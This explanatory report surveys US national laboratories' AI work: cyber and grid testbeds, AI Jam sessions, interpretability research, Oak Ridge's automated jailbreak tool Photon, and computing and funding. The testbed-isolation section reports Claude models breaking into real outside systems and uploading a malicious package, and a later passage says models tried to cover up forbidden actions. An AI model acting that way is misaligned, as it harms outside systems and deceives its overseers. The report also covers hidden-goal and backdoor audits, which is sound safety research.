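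ALOHA reportedly took three hours to do a job that the laboratory estimated would usually take several weeks. The laboratory did not report a comparison with a team working without AI. Anthropic describes the three hours as the time to reconstruct the attack, while Pacific Northwest describes them as the time to defend against it. The saving is still probably real. Several weeks is at least 80 working hours, so even if the laboratory overestimated the usual time by a factor of five, ALOHA would have been about five times faster.

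The test is weaker evidence about danger. Security experts built ALOHA, wrote its tools and gave it an attack that someone had already carried out. Neither account reports how often ALOHA succeeded, whether it could invent a new attack or how much it would help a beginner. Claude Sonnet 4 is also well behind current models, which might need less help from experts.

### Real equipment at Idaho and Sandia

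Idaho National Laboratory has the most realistic site for these tests. *Critical Infrastructure Test Range Complex (CITRC)* (2026) describes a full-scale electric grid on the laboratory's 890-square-mile desert site. Line crews can rearrange the grid, and engineers can cause real electrical faults on it in extreme heat or cold. In 2025 the laboratory launched Testing for AI Grid Resilience, a programme to find and reduce the risks of using AI to manage grids (Huffman, *TAIGR*, 2025). AVEVA, an industrial software company, partnered with the laboratory to assess the safety of AI models on the grid, according to its conference notice, *AI Safety on the Electric Power Grid*. Neither the laboratory nor AVEVA appears to have published scores.

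A Sandia team has tested an AI system that controls grid voltage as supply and demand change. According to Sandia Lab News, the team began with computer simulations, moved to a laboratory with real grid hardware, and then ran demonstrations at two sites in Lubbock, Texas. The engineers were testing their own control system, which is a much narrower task than evaluating a general-purpose model, but the same progression toward realistic conditions would suit an AI agent. Developers can easily fix faults that appear in simulation, and only systems that pass need to be tested where they could affect real customers.

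Other laboratory projects apply AI to the grid without evaluating its safety. Sandia uses language models to help utilities detect cyber threats, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026). Argonne funded *GridMind* (2025), a set of AI agents that analyse power systems.

### The AI Jam sessions

At an "AI Jam", scientists bring problems from their own work and spend a day trying to solve them with a frontier model. Argonne held an early session on 1 November 2024 and recorded 180 conversations with OpenAI's o1-preview. Afterwards, 82% of the researchers rated such models as very important or critical to their team's success, and 59% reported a noticeable or significant gain in productivity. About half (51%) compared the model to a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher, but only 21% thought its solutions were notably novel.

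To find out why o1-preview fell short, Cappello and colleagues had another model, Llama 3.3, assess 125 of the conversations. Its summary listed o1-preview's knowledge and clear explanations as strengths, and its judgement of evidence and design of experiments as weaknesses. The researchers treat this as a trial of the method, because AI judges can make things up and tend to be too generous.

The much larger "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session" took place at nine laboratories on 28 February 2025. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* puts attendance at about 1,500, while Plata and Yazak's *It's Time to Jam*, an account from Brookhaven, puts it at more than 1,600. By OpenAI's count, participants worked on over 4,000 research questions and typed over 20,000 prompts. They used reasoning models from OpenAI, including o3-mini, and some laboratories also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

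The published examples are mixed:

- Russell Bent of Los Alamos asked for a program to model the flow of natural gas through pipelines. The AI produced code that could go straight into existing software, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025).
- Paul Baity of Brookhaven wanted code for a physics simulation. The model made an error in a particle's spin and could not work out which files needed changing. Baity got a working program after most of a day, and judged that for moderately complex tasks, writing the prompts probably takes as long as writing the code.
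- Chuntian Cao, also of Brookhaven, asked for help with a new way to simulate how water scatters X-rays. The model gave correct background values but did not solve the problem, which nobody had solved before.
- At Pacific Northwest, more than 100 scientists tried questions on subjects such as cybersecurity, power grids and soil microbes. The day converted many sceptics, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025).

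Pacific Northwest promised a follow-up report on the findings, but none appears to be public. The event's rules give the companies a good deal of control over what outsiders can learn. Under Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), companies can flag material for removal from the shared records. Publications cannot link results to a particular model unless all participating companies agree, so a company whose model did badly could block a comparison. The companies can also train on the records, which could improve their models but would make the questions unreliable for later tests.

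Scientists can judge a model's usefulness well, but these sessions are a poor test of danger. The participants chose legitimate problems, and the event did not ask them to defeat the models' safeguards. Because they were experts, they also could not show what a beginner might achieve with the same help. A single answer can make a model dangerous, but usefulness depends on typical questions, so a survey would give an excellent rating to a model that helped with 3,999 questions and gave a workable plan for an attack in reply to one more.

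A test of how dangerous an AI model is has to cover dangerous subjects or close substitutes for them. Argonne and Livermore do this with ChemRisk, a set of chemistry questions. Some require a model to predict a compound's density and heat of formation, which help determine how powerful an explosive is.

### From the simulation to the real grid

An AI can do well in a testbed and badly on the real system, because every simulation leaves something out. The *PowerAgentBench-SS* pilot, for example, speeds up its calculations with a standard shortcut that assumes voltages stay at normal levels. An agent could therefore get a perfect score without ever encountering voltage collapse, which has caused large blackouts.

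Running a simulator more times will not reveal a mistake if the simulator leaves out the conditions that cause it. Suppose an AI system adjusts a substation once a minute, or 525,600 times a year. By the rule of three, testers would need about 1.6 million decisions without a serious mistake to be 95% confident that it makes fewer than one such mistake a year on average. A simulator can easily produce that many, but they would support this conclusion only for the conditions it simulates.

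A failed attack in a testbed is only weak evidence that the real system is secure, because the real system may have weaknesses the copy lacks, such as an old modem or a careless contractor. A successful attack is more informative, because engineers can check whether the same weakness exists in the real system. Tests on real hardware match the real system more closely but take longer, and laboratories cannot black out a city to test how an AI responds.

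Stewart and colleagues recommend matching precautions to the harm a mistake could cause. An AI that writes energy reports for customers can work with little supervision, but one that disconnects equipment to protect the grid may need a conventional backup system and a way for people to take over.

### Keeping the AI inside the test

A testbed is safe only if the AI inside it cannot reach outside systems. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted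 evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Staff have to check a testbed's isolation by trying to reach outside addresses from within it before the AI starts, and by monitoring the AI's connections throughout. Telling a model that its environment isn't real does not contain it, and may make it less careful if the isolation fails. The checks matter even more for infrastructure, because an agent that escaped from a grid or water testbed might already have a working attack on industrial equipment.

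Pacific Northwest describes ALOHA's target as a "siloed, offline environment", but has not published how it checked this. A commercial model normally runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, so a testbed that uses one usually needs an outside connection. An open-weight model can run entirely inside the testbed, and so can a commercial model if its developer agrees to install it on a laboratory's own machines, as OpenAI did on Venado at Los Alamos. Idaho's test grid draws its power from a utility, so engineers there must also prevent faults they cause on purpose from spreading to the utility's lines.

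## Research on what happens inside models

A testbed shows what an AI does to a power grid or a water plant, but not how the model arrived at its actions. Interpretability researchers study this by examining the model's internals. The national laboratories have published some interpretability research, mainly to help scientists trust the models they use. The laboratories have also built tools for finding attacks that make a model fail. Most of the known work on deception and hidden goals in frontier models takes place at the companies that develop them, which can examine the internals of models that outsiders can only query.

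### Three aims

An engineer who uses a model to inspect 3D-printed parts may want to know why it rejected one. The model may have detected a gap between layers, or it may have reacted to a shadow in the photograph. The engineer can cut the part open and look for a gap, so this kind of explanation is fairly easy to check.

Security researchers want to know why a model fails under attack, for example why a small sticker makes it misread a road sign. Success is easy to measure because an attack either works or doesn't, but researchers can find an attack that works without learning why.

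Safety researchers may suspect that a frontier model is deceiving people or has a hidden goal. This suspicion is the hardest to check because nobody knows the answer in advance unless researchers planted the goal.

Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at the others, even though people call all of this work interpretability and some of the tools are the same. For example, a researcher who can find the part of a model that represents bathrooms may still miss a plan to mislead a tester.

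### Sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a model turns one long list of numbers into another. Researchers call each list an internal state and each position in it a neuron. They would like every neuron to represent one thing, but many seem to represent several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

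The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts than neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. They record internal states from a trained model, which they leave unchanged, and the autoencoder learns to rewrite each state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The list might be 32 times as long as the original state, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). Each entry is called a feature, and researchers hope it stands for one concept.

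The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns the state *x* into the list of features *z*, and a decoder uses *z* to build a copy of the state, *x̂*. Training adjusts both parts to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the state and its copy. The second term is the sum of the sizes of all the features, multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. Without the second term, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once without explaining anything.

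Suppose a state has only two numbers, *x* = (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features. The decoder stores a pattern for each one: (1, 0) for fur, (0, 1) for pointed ears and (0.6, 0.8) for cats. To build the copy, it multiplies each pattern by its feature's value and adds the results. Every pattern has length 1, which stops the autoencoder from avoiding the penalty by pairing tiny features with enormous patterns. With λ = 0.1, four possible lists give these losses:

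| *z* (fur, ears, cat) | Copy *x̂* | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4) | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 4.95) | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

Fur and ears together copy the state perfectly, but the cat feature does so with a smaller penalty. The list with the lowest loss sets the cat feature slightly too low, at 4.95, because the penalty is smaller for smaller values. With a λ of 10 or more, that list would be all zeros.

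Many researchers avoid this distortion by dropping the penalty and keeping only the few largest features. Here the encoder could multiply the state by each pattern to get 3, 4 and 5. Keeping only the 5 would then make the copy exact.

The example also shows a weakness of the method, because someone checking whether the model had noticed pointed ears would find that feature at zero, even though the cat feature covers the ears. Training produces whatever features make the loss small, so researchers do not choose them and have to work out what each one means, often by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Position* (2025) recommends using sparse autoencoders to "Discover Unknowns", and they suit that purpose better than searching for a known concept.

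### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model starts with a list of concepts written by researchers. The model scores each concept, then bases its prediction only on those scores.

Suppose a model rates a picture 0.9 for fur, 0.8 for pointed ears and 0.1 for feathers, and the weights for "cat" are 2, 1 and −3. The cat score is (2 × 0.9) + (1 × 0.8) − (3 × 0.1) = 2.3. A user can see that fur contributed most. If the fur is actually part of a rug, the user can set that concept to 0, and the cat score falls to 0.5.

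This gives people far more control than a sparse autoencoder does, because every concept has a name and a known effect. But the model can use only the concepts on the list, so a physicist who lists the known ways a fuel capsule can fail will not learn about any others from it.

### Livermore's combination of the two

Four researchers at Lawrence Livermore and two at the University of California, San Diego, combined the methods in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025). They first tested how useful an ordinary sparse autoencoder's features are. They presented the work at a leading computer vision conference in June 2026.

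They trained the autoencoder on the internal states of CLIP, an openly available model that matches pictures with text, as it processed ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Each state had 1,024 numbers, and the autoencoder had 64 times as many features, or 65,536.

They then gave each feature two scores. For interpretability, they compared how strongly the feature responded to each photograph with CLIP's ratings of how well various concepts described that photograph. The best-matching concept became the feature's label, and the closeness of the match became its score. For steerability, they connected CLIP to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. They showed LLaVA a blank white image, set one feature to a high value and asked for a one-word description. If the feature's label was "bread" and LLaVA answered "bread", the feature scored well.

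Only 18.8% of the features were above average on both scores, and 36.3% were below average on both. Another 19.9% were above average only for interpretability, and 25.0% only for steerability. The two properties were almost unrelated. About 49% of the more interpretable features were also above average for steerability, compared with 41% of the less interpretable ones. A researcher who finds a feature that responds clearly to one concept therefore has little reason to expect that amplifying it will change what the model does. Because the cut-offs are averages, these figures do not measure how many features are good enough for a particular job.

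This matters for safety as well as science. A monitor may watch a feature that is accurately labelled "deception" but plays little part in the model's behaviour.

Many concepts had no feature. The autoencoder covered 96.3% of a list of 1,197 simple visual concepts, but only 72.8% and 55.3% of two longer lists based on ImageNet, the set of photographs it was trained on. It covered 28% of 20,000 common English words, though many of those words refer to things that are hard to photograph.

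Kulkarni and colleagues repaired the autoencoder in two stages. They first deleted the features with the lowest combined scores, keeping 30,000. Then they added new features for concepts on a user's list that were missing from those 30,000. They trained the new features to recover the accuracy lost through the deletions, to respond to their assigned concepts, and to be useful for steering. Another version of CLIP supplied the labels, so nobody had to label photographs by hand. The result is no longer a true bottleneck, since information can still pass through the 30,000 old features.

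The table compares the ordinary autoencoder with the repaired one. All scores run from 0 to 1. UnCLIP generates images, so the researchers measured its steering by comparing pictures rather than words. Its steering scores are therefore not comparable with those of the two LLaVA models.

| Model | Match with a concept | Consistency of the images that activate a feature | Steering with all other features off | Steering from a blank image |
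|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.154 → 0.244 | 0.517 → 0.556 | 0.198 → 0.261 | 0.203 → 0.250 |
| LLaVA-MORE | 0.194 → 0.291 | 0.553 → 0.598 | 0.179 → 0.192 | 0.177 → 0.189 |
| UnCLIP | 0.058 → 0.092 | 0.540 → 0.594 | 0.642 → 0.659 | 0.654 → 0.664 |

The paper reports average improvements of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. The steerability figure seems to be wrong because the paper lists LLaVA-MORE's average gain as 14%, which is the sum of its two gains (7.3% and 6.8%). Their average is 7%, which lowers the average steerability improvement to about 12.2%. The interpretability figure is correct, but it averages gains of 50% to 59% in matching a concept with gains of only 8% to 10% in consistency.

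Most of the improvement comes from deleting weak features, which raises the average without improving the features that remain. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the old features that survived already averaged 0.238 for matching a concept and 0.263 for steering with other features off. Adding the new features raised the matching average slightly, to 0.244, and lowered the steering average slightly, to 0.261.

The new features matched their concepts better than the old ones did (0.323). They also steered better than the original average, though less well than the surviving old features. Adding features can give users one for a concept they asked for, which deletion cannot do. Some of the new features failed oddly. For example, turning up the feature for "canine" made LLaVA answer "computer".

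Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says its scientists need to trust the models they build into their research. It suggests that a user's list could describe the physical states or structures in an experiment. Kowshik Thopalli, one of the researchers, expects the method to work for any foundation model that handles several kinds of data. This is plausible but untested. The published experiments used everyday photographs and fairly small open models, and examined only the part of each model that processes images. A separate team developed AlignSAE, a similar method for text, at about the same time.

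A weapons laboratory would find it hard to use this method to look for classified knowledge. The labels come from CLIP, so CLIP must already recognise a concept before anyone can train a feature for it. That works for a cat or a centrifuge in a photograph, but not for a classified detail of warhead design. Cleared experts would have to write those examples themselves, on a computer approved for classified material.

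### Attacks on models at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) founded its Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in September 2023 (Ballard, 2023, *ORNL launches new Center for AI Security Research*). CAISER is unrelated to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Its partners include the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA. ORNL's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes a mission to find and reduce weaknesses in AI systems of every size, from small devices to supercomputers.

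Some of these weaknesses follow from simple arithmetic. A simple model might decide whether a picture shows a truck by multiplying each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, too little for a person to notice, in the direction that lowers the score. If the weights have an average size of 0.1, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10, which may be enough to make the model miss the truck. Real models are more complicated, but many small changes to the pixels can still add up to a large change in the result.

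Real-world attackers seldom control every pixel. They might be able to put a sticker on a truck's door but not on its windscreen. Oak Ridge's interactive tool, Lantern, lets a specialist design an attack under limits like these. *Lantern*, from CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, explains that users repeatedly adjust an attack by hand and test it, and can confine a sticker to one region of an image. Someone who knows how trucks look from a drone can thus rule out attacks that would fail in practice.

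Photon automates the search for vulnerabilities in AI models. Jamison (2026), in *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale*, reported its introduction in March 2026. Oak Ridge built it from DeepHyper, software that tests many settings to find the ones that make a neural network perform best. Photon instead looks for the settings that make an attack most damaging. It starts with known attacks from the scientific literature, refines the ones that work and keeps looking for new ones until the model's performance stops getting worse. Many attack programs run at once and share their results directly, so none has to wait for a central manager.

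ORNL's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* reports that on Frontier, the laboratory's largest supercomputer, Photon can send 60,000 jailbreak prompts (inputs designed to get past a model's restrictions) an hour. Photon also kept 1,920 graphics processors busy more than 95% of the time. ORNL estimates that people might need years to do the same work, though that depends on how long they spend on each prompt. One person working full time would need about six months at one minute a prompt, or five years at ten minutes a prompt.

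These figures measure speed. The announcement does not report how many of the prompts worked or on which models, so it is hard to tell whether Photon finds more weaknesses than a small team with good ideas. The sixty thousand prompts may be variations on one technique. Nobody can read that many replies in an hour, so successful jailbreaks have to be identified by a program. If it wrongly counted 1% of failures as successes, it would produce about 600 false discoveries an hour.

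"We still don’t fully understand how AI models make decisions," Edmon Begoli, who directs CAISER, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. He expected Lantern and Photon to give insight into this. The tools can narrow down the possible explanations. If a model misreads a truck only when a sticker covers its wheels, it probably relies on the wheels. But to learn what went wrong inside the model, someone has to compare its internal states with and without the sticker. The published descriptions of both tools focus on finding attacks, which developers can often block before anyone understands them.

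### Where the laboratories' work falls

The Energy Department funded *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) under Argonne's contract, and the researchers used the laboratory's computers. Attribution means estimating how much each possible cause contributed to a model's output. One simple method is to remove a word from the question and see what changes. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% when asked for the capital of France, and 5% when the word "France" is missing, that word accounts for most of the answer's probability. Words can act together, so removing them one at a time may give a misleading result.

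The table sorts this research by its main aim. It includes the chemistry tests by Cappello and colleagues at Argonne because a model whose answer changes with the notation is unreliable for science.

| Main aim | Work | Laboratory | What the researchers examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining models for scientific use | Kulkarni and colleagues | Lawrence Livermore | Features inside image models |
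| Explaining models for scientific use | *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* | Argonne | Causes of a language model's output |
| Explaining models for scientific use | Cappello and colleagues | Argonne | Changes in answers when the notation changes |
| Finding failures under attack | Lantern | Oak Ridge | Attacks that specialists adjust by hand |
| Finding failures under attack | Photon | Oak Ridge | Attacks that software refines automatically |
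| Detecting deception or hidden goals | None known | | |

There may well be more such research. Laboratory scientists often publish with university colleagues, as Livermore's did, which makes their papers easy to overlook, and classified work would not appear at all. But the laboratories' priorities also suggest that they do little interpretability research. Livermore highlights AI for the nuclear stockpile, fusion, new materials and manufacturing, including the inspection of 3D-printed parts. Its *CASC Newsletter* presents the interpretability research as a way to make AI trustworthy for "mission-critical science". A project to adapt foundation models to specialised tasks partly funded Livermore's study.

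This choice is sensible for laboratories whose main job is science and weapons. They have also had little encouragement to choose differently, since the AI Action Plan gave its interpretability programme to DARPA. But it leaves them with little published experience in the kind of interpretability that would help them judge a frontier model's honesty.

### What company researchers do

Companies, non-profits and universities have set most of the agenda for research on hidden goals. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Harvard and MIT.

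OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to investigate a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Researchers collected 35 pairs of replies, each with an acceptable and a misaligned reply to the same prompt. They calculated how much each feature contributed to the two replies and picked the 100 features whose contributions differed most. Many of these were related to words such as "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "hacker". The researchers then checked separately whether the features helped cause the behaviour, which Livermore's results show is necessary.

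The leading teams have scaled back their ambition to explain models completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to problems whose solutions it could measure. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long tried to break models into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. It now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

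Anthropic had two pressing reasons to study what happens inside its models. The models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needed to find out why. Models were also becoming harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If less of a model's thinking appears in its text, a monitor has to look at its internal states.

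Fully explaining what happens inside models has proved difficult, according to Lindsey, but translating their internal states into text has gone better. Anthropic trains Claude to turn its internal states into readable sentences. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes a related method, in which a specially trained language model receives another model's internal states and answers questions about them. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though it does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A fluent translation can be wrong, and readers find it harder to doubt than a list of numbers.

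Some researchers now question whether sparse autoencoders are needed. In an essay, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that earlier researchers misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In one older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of them did. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, but others are taking it seriously. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

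*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested ordinary neurons on practical tasks. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as methods that require extra training. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. If these results hold up, the laboratories could avoid the expense of training an autoencoder for each model and apply Livermore's way of scoring features directly to neurons.

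Livermore's research fits this practical turn better than its subject suggests. Its researchers discarded more than half of the features and added the ones a user wanted, rather than trying to explain all of CLIP. Livermore differs from the companies mainly in that it looked for objects and scenes, while they look for signs of fraud and concealment in models they are about to sell.

### Access to closed models

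Outsiders often argue that they cannot do this research because companies keep their best models closed. This is technically correct for the methods described here, because a sparse autoencoder takes the model's internal state *x* as input. The public description of the Commerce Department's testing agreements does not mention access to that internal state.

The best direct evidence comes from a contest that the research newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarised in 2025. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. One team, which had only the access an ordinary customer would have, failed to find the goal. A later analysis of eight methods found that searching the training data and examining sparse autoencoder features worked best.

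One team's failure is weak evidence, and the contest does not show that the team failed because it lacked access to internal states. Searching the training data also worked well, and a company can share either the training data or the weights without the other. The researchers also found it promising to have the model play another character, which shared its knowledge but had less reason to keep the secret. A laboratory with only chat access could already try this.

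Open-weight models remove the obstacle for much of this research. Anyone who downloads one can record its internal states, change them, train an autoencoder on them or compare the model with a modified copy. Livermore's study depended on such models, and so does a surprising amount of research connected with the companies. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) improved a tool for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers, in a project under Anthropic's fellowship programme. They released the code and a demonstration on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

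Shone and Dunlap, also in the fellowship programme, worked on open-weight models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours. Some of the models had backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input. By comparing each neuron before and after this training, Shone and Dunlap could help an auditor find what had changed. This work requires no permission from a frontier company. A government faces a similar problem when it wants to use a model that somebody else has modified.

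Their work on unlearning is even closer to the weapons laboratories' job. Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous information from a model, which would be especially useful for open-weight models because no classifier protects them after release. Shone and Dunlap tested models from which hazardous knowledge about hacking had supposedly been removed. Most of the methods they examined appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so someone with the weights might be able to recover it. A weapons laboratory could run the same test for nuclear knowledge.

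The laboratories have not published studies of what happens inside the newest Claude or GPT models because they lack access to them. They have also published little on hidden goals in models that anyone can download, which their missions and choice of projects explain better than lack of access does.

Open-weight models are still an imperfect substitute. A hidden goal that researchers trained into a model is probably easier to trace than one that developed by accident from many sources. Some behaviours, such as Mythos 5.2's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, may also appear only in the most capable models. A laboratory that practises its methods on Qwen would still have to repeat the work on Mythos to learn whether Mythos is honest.

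Los Alamos has an unusual opportunity to study the internal states of OpenAI's reasoning models because the models run on its Venado supercomputer. Recording these states is technically straightforward once a model's weights are on a laboratory's machine, so the remaining obstacle would be the terms of the agreement with OpenAI. The company could let laboratory scientists study the model on Venado without the weights leaving the building.

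## Computing, money and people

The laboratories have ample computing power for research on what happens inside models. One of their large supercomputers could run a substantial interpretability study in about 15 minutes. Training a model that rivals the best from AI companies would take the same machine years, so the laboratories mostly use models those companies supply. The Energy Department's main AI programme, the Genesis Mission, funds the use of AI in science. Of its first 278 projects, eight have titles about protecting or checking AI itself. Nobody has published a count of the laboratory staff who work on AI safety.

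### The machines

El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore mainly simulates nuclear weapons, and most of its work is classified. Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne serve open science, and researchers from universities and companies compete for time on them. Venado at Los Alamos is far smaller, but it runs OpenAI's models.

All four supercomputers get most of their speed from accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once. El Capitan has about 44,500 of them, Aurora 63,700, Frontier 37,900 and Venado 2,560, for a total of roughly 149,000.

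Amazon's Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Anthropic uses, had nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own AI chips in October 2025, more than three times as many chips as the four laboratory machines combined. This comparison is rough because the chips differ in speed and the laboratories bought theirs partly for physics simulations, which need more precise arithmetic than AI does. Companies have kept building since then.

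The Energy Department is trying to catch up. It brought Lux, the Genesis Mission's first AI supercomputer, online in less than a year, according to the department's *FACT SHEET* (2026). Nvidia and Oracle have agreed to build two larger systems at Argonne, Equinox with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice with 100,000. Solstice would have more than twice as many accelerators as El Capitan, and they would be faster.

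### How much computing an interpretability study needs

Suppose researchers want to train a sparse autoencoder with a million features on an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, using 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. (Livermore's autoencoder for images had 65,536 features.) Suppose also that the supercomputer performs 3 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, about a fifth of Frontier's rated speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI.

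1. Running text through a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The cost is 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ = 1.4 × 10²¹ operations.
2. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models have internal states of 8,192 numbers. The autoencoder's encoder and decoder each need a weight for every pairing of a number with a feature, so together they have 2 × 8,192 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.64 × 10¹⁰ weights.
3. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or 6 × (1.64 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10²⁰ operations.
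4. The total is about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. At 3 × 10¹⁸ a second, that takes 800 seconds, or 13 minutes.

This covers one layer of the model. Training autoencoders for all 80 layers would take between seven and eight hours, since the researchers need to run the text through the model only once.

Training a frontier model takes much more computation. At the same speed, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take 5.3 years. Even a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, would take just over a year.

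The assumed speed is a conservative estimate for the larger machines. The table instead assumes 30% of each chip's rated speed, which is realistic for well-tuned training.

| System | Operator or site | Accelerators | Autoencoder study | Training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 | 53 minutes | 21 years |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 37,900 | 9 minutes | 3.6 years |
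| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | 44,500 | 3 minutes | 1.2 years |
| Aurora | Argonne | 63,700 | 2.5 minutes | 1 year |
| Solstice (planned) | Argonne | 100,000 | 36 seconds | 12 weeks |
| Project Rainier (October 2025) | Amazon, for Anthropic | Nearly 500,000 | 24 seconds | 8 weeks |

These times assume uninterrupted use of a whole machine. In practice, a small team would use part of a machine for longer. Frontier has about 9,400 nodes, each a separate computer, so thirteen minutes on the whole machine is about 2,000 node-hours. A project that wins time through INCITE, the main public competition for Frontier and Aurora, commonly gets hundreds of thousands of node-hours, enough to run the study more than a hundred times.

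So a lack of computing power can't explain why the laboratories have published so little on how language models work internally. They could repeat the study with different settings and still use a tiny share of a year's computer time. With a model of a trillion active parameters, the first step would take about 14 times as long, but still less than two hours at the cautious speed. The laboratories would still need permission to load such a model and people who knew what to look for.

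El Capitan could in theory complete the training run for a rival model in 14 months, but the weapons laboratories would have to stop simulating weapons on it for all that time. The model would also be out of date by the time it was finished, and companies use a great deal of additional computing for experiments before and after the main run. Solstice would weaken the case against training a rival model, because it could finish a run of that size in about three months. A government that wanted its own frontier model would then run short of data and skilled staff before it ran short of chips.

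### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Its goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. Progress will be hard to check because scientists have no agreed measure of productivity or impact.

The Energy Department is building the American Science and Security Platform, which will connect supercomputers, laboratory equipment, scientific data and AI models. The platform includes the American Science Cloud, where researchers will share data and software. The Transformational AI Models Consortium prepares data and builds AI models for science. Research teams work on a list of national challenges that includes fusion energy, critical minerals and the power grid. The list grew from 26 to 33 challenges in the first year.

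The public figures for the mission's money mix grants, budget requests and donated services:

| Money | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| First awards, December 2025 | More than $320 million | Mainly to start building the platform |
| Call for research projects, March 2026 | $293.76 million | The amount the department expected to have available |
| Largest project, July 2026 | $60 million | Three years of work on nuclear energy |
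| Twelve large projects, October 2026 | $159 million | Awards for the programme's second phase |
| Partners' commitments, by November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models and other help |
| Commitments from federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Spending on AI research across the government |
| Request for the AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | Both chambers of Congress rejected it |
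| Senate draft, 2027 | $467.8 million | A ceiling for related work in three Energy Department offices |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. The December figure comes from insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), and the agencies' total from E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*.

By October 2026 the Department of Energy had chosen 297 projects involving 369 institutions. It has not given a total cost, but the terms of its call, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), allow an estimate. A Phase I project gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show whether AI gives its team a real advantage. A Phase II project is larger and lasts three years. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the 12 Phase II awards made in October at $159 million,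 or about $13 million each.

If the nuclear project and those 12 are the only large ones, the other 284 cost between $142 million and $213 million, and the whole portfolio costs between $361 million and $432 million. This is well above the $293.76 million in the call, so the department has probably found more money or plans to pay for the later years from future budgets.

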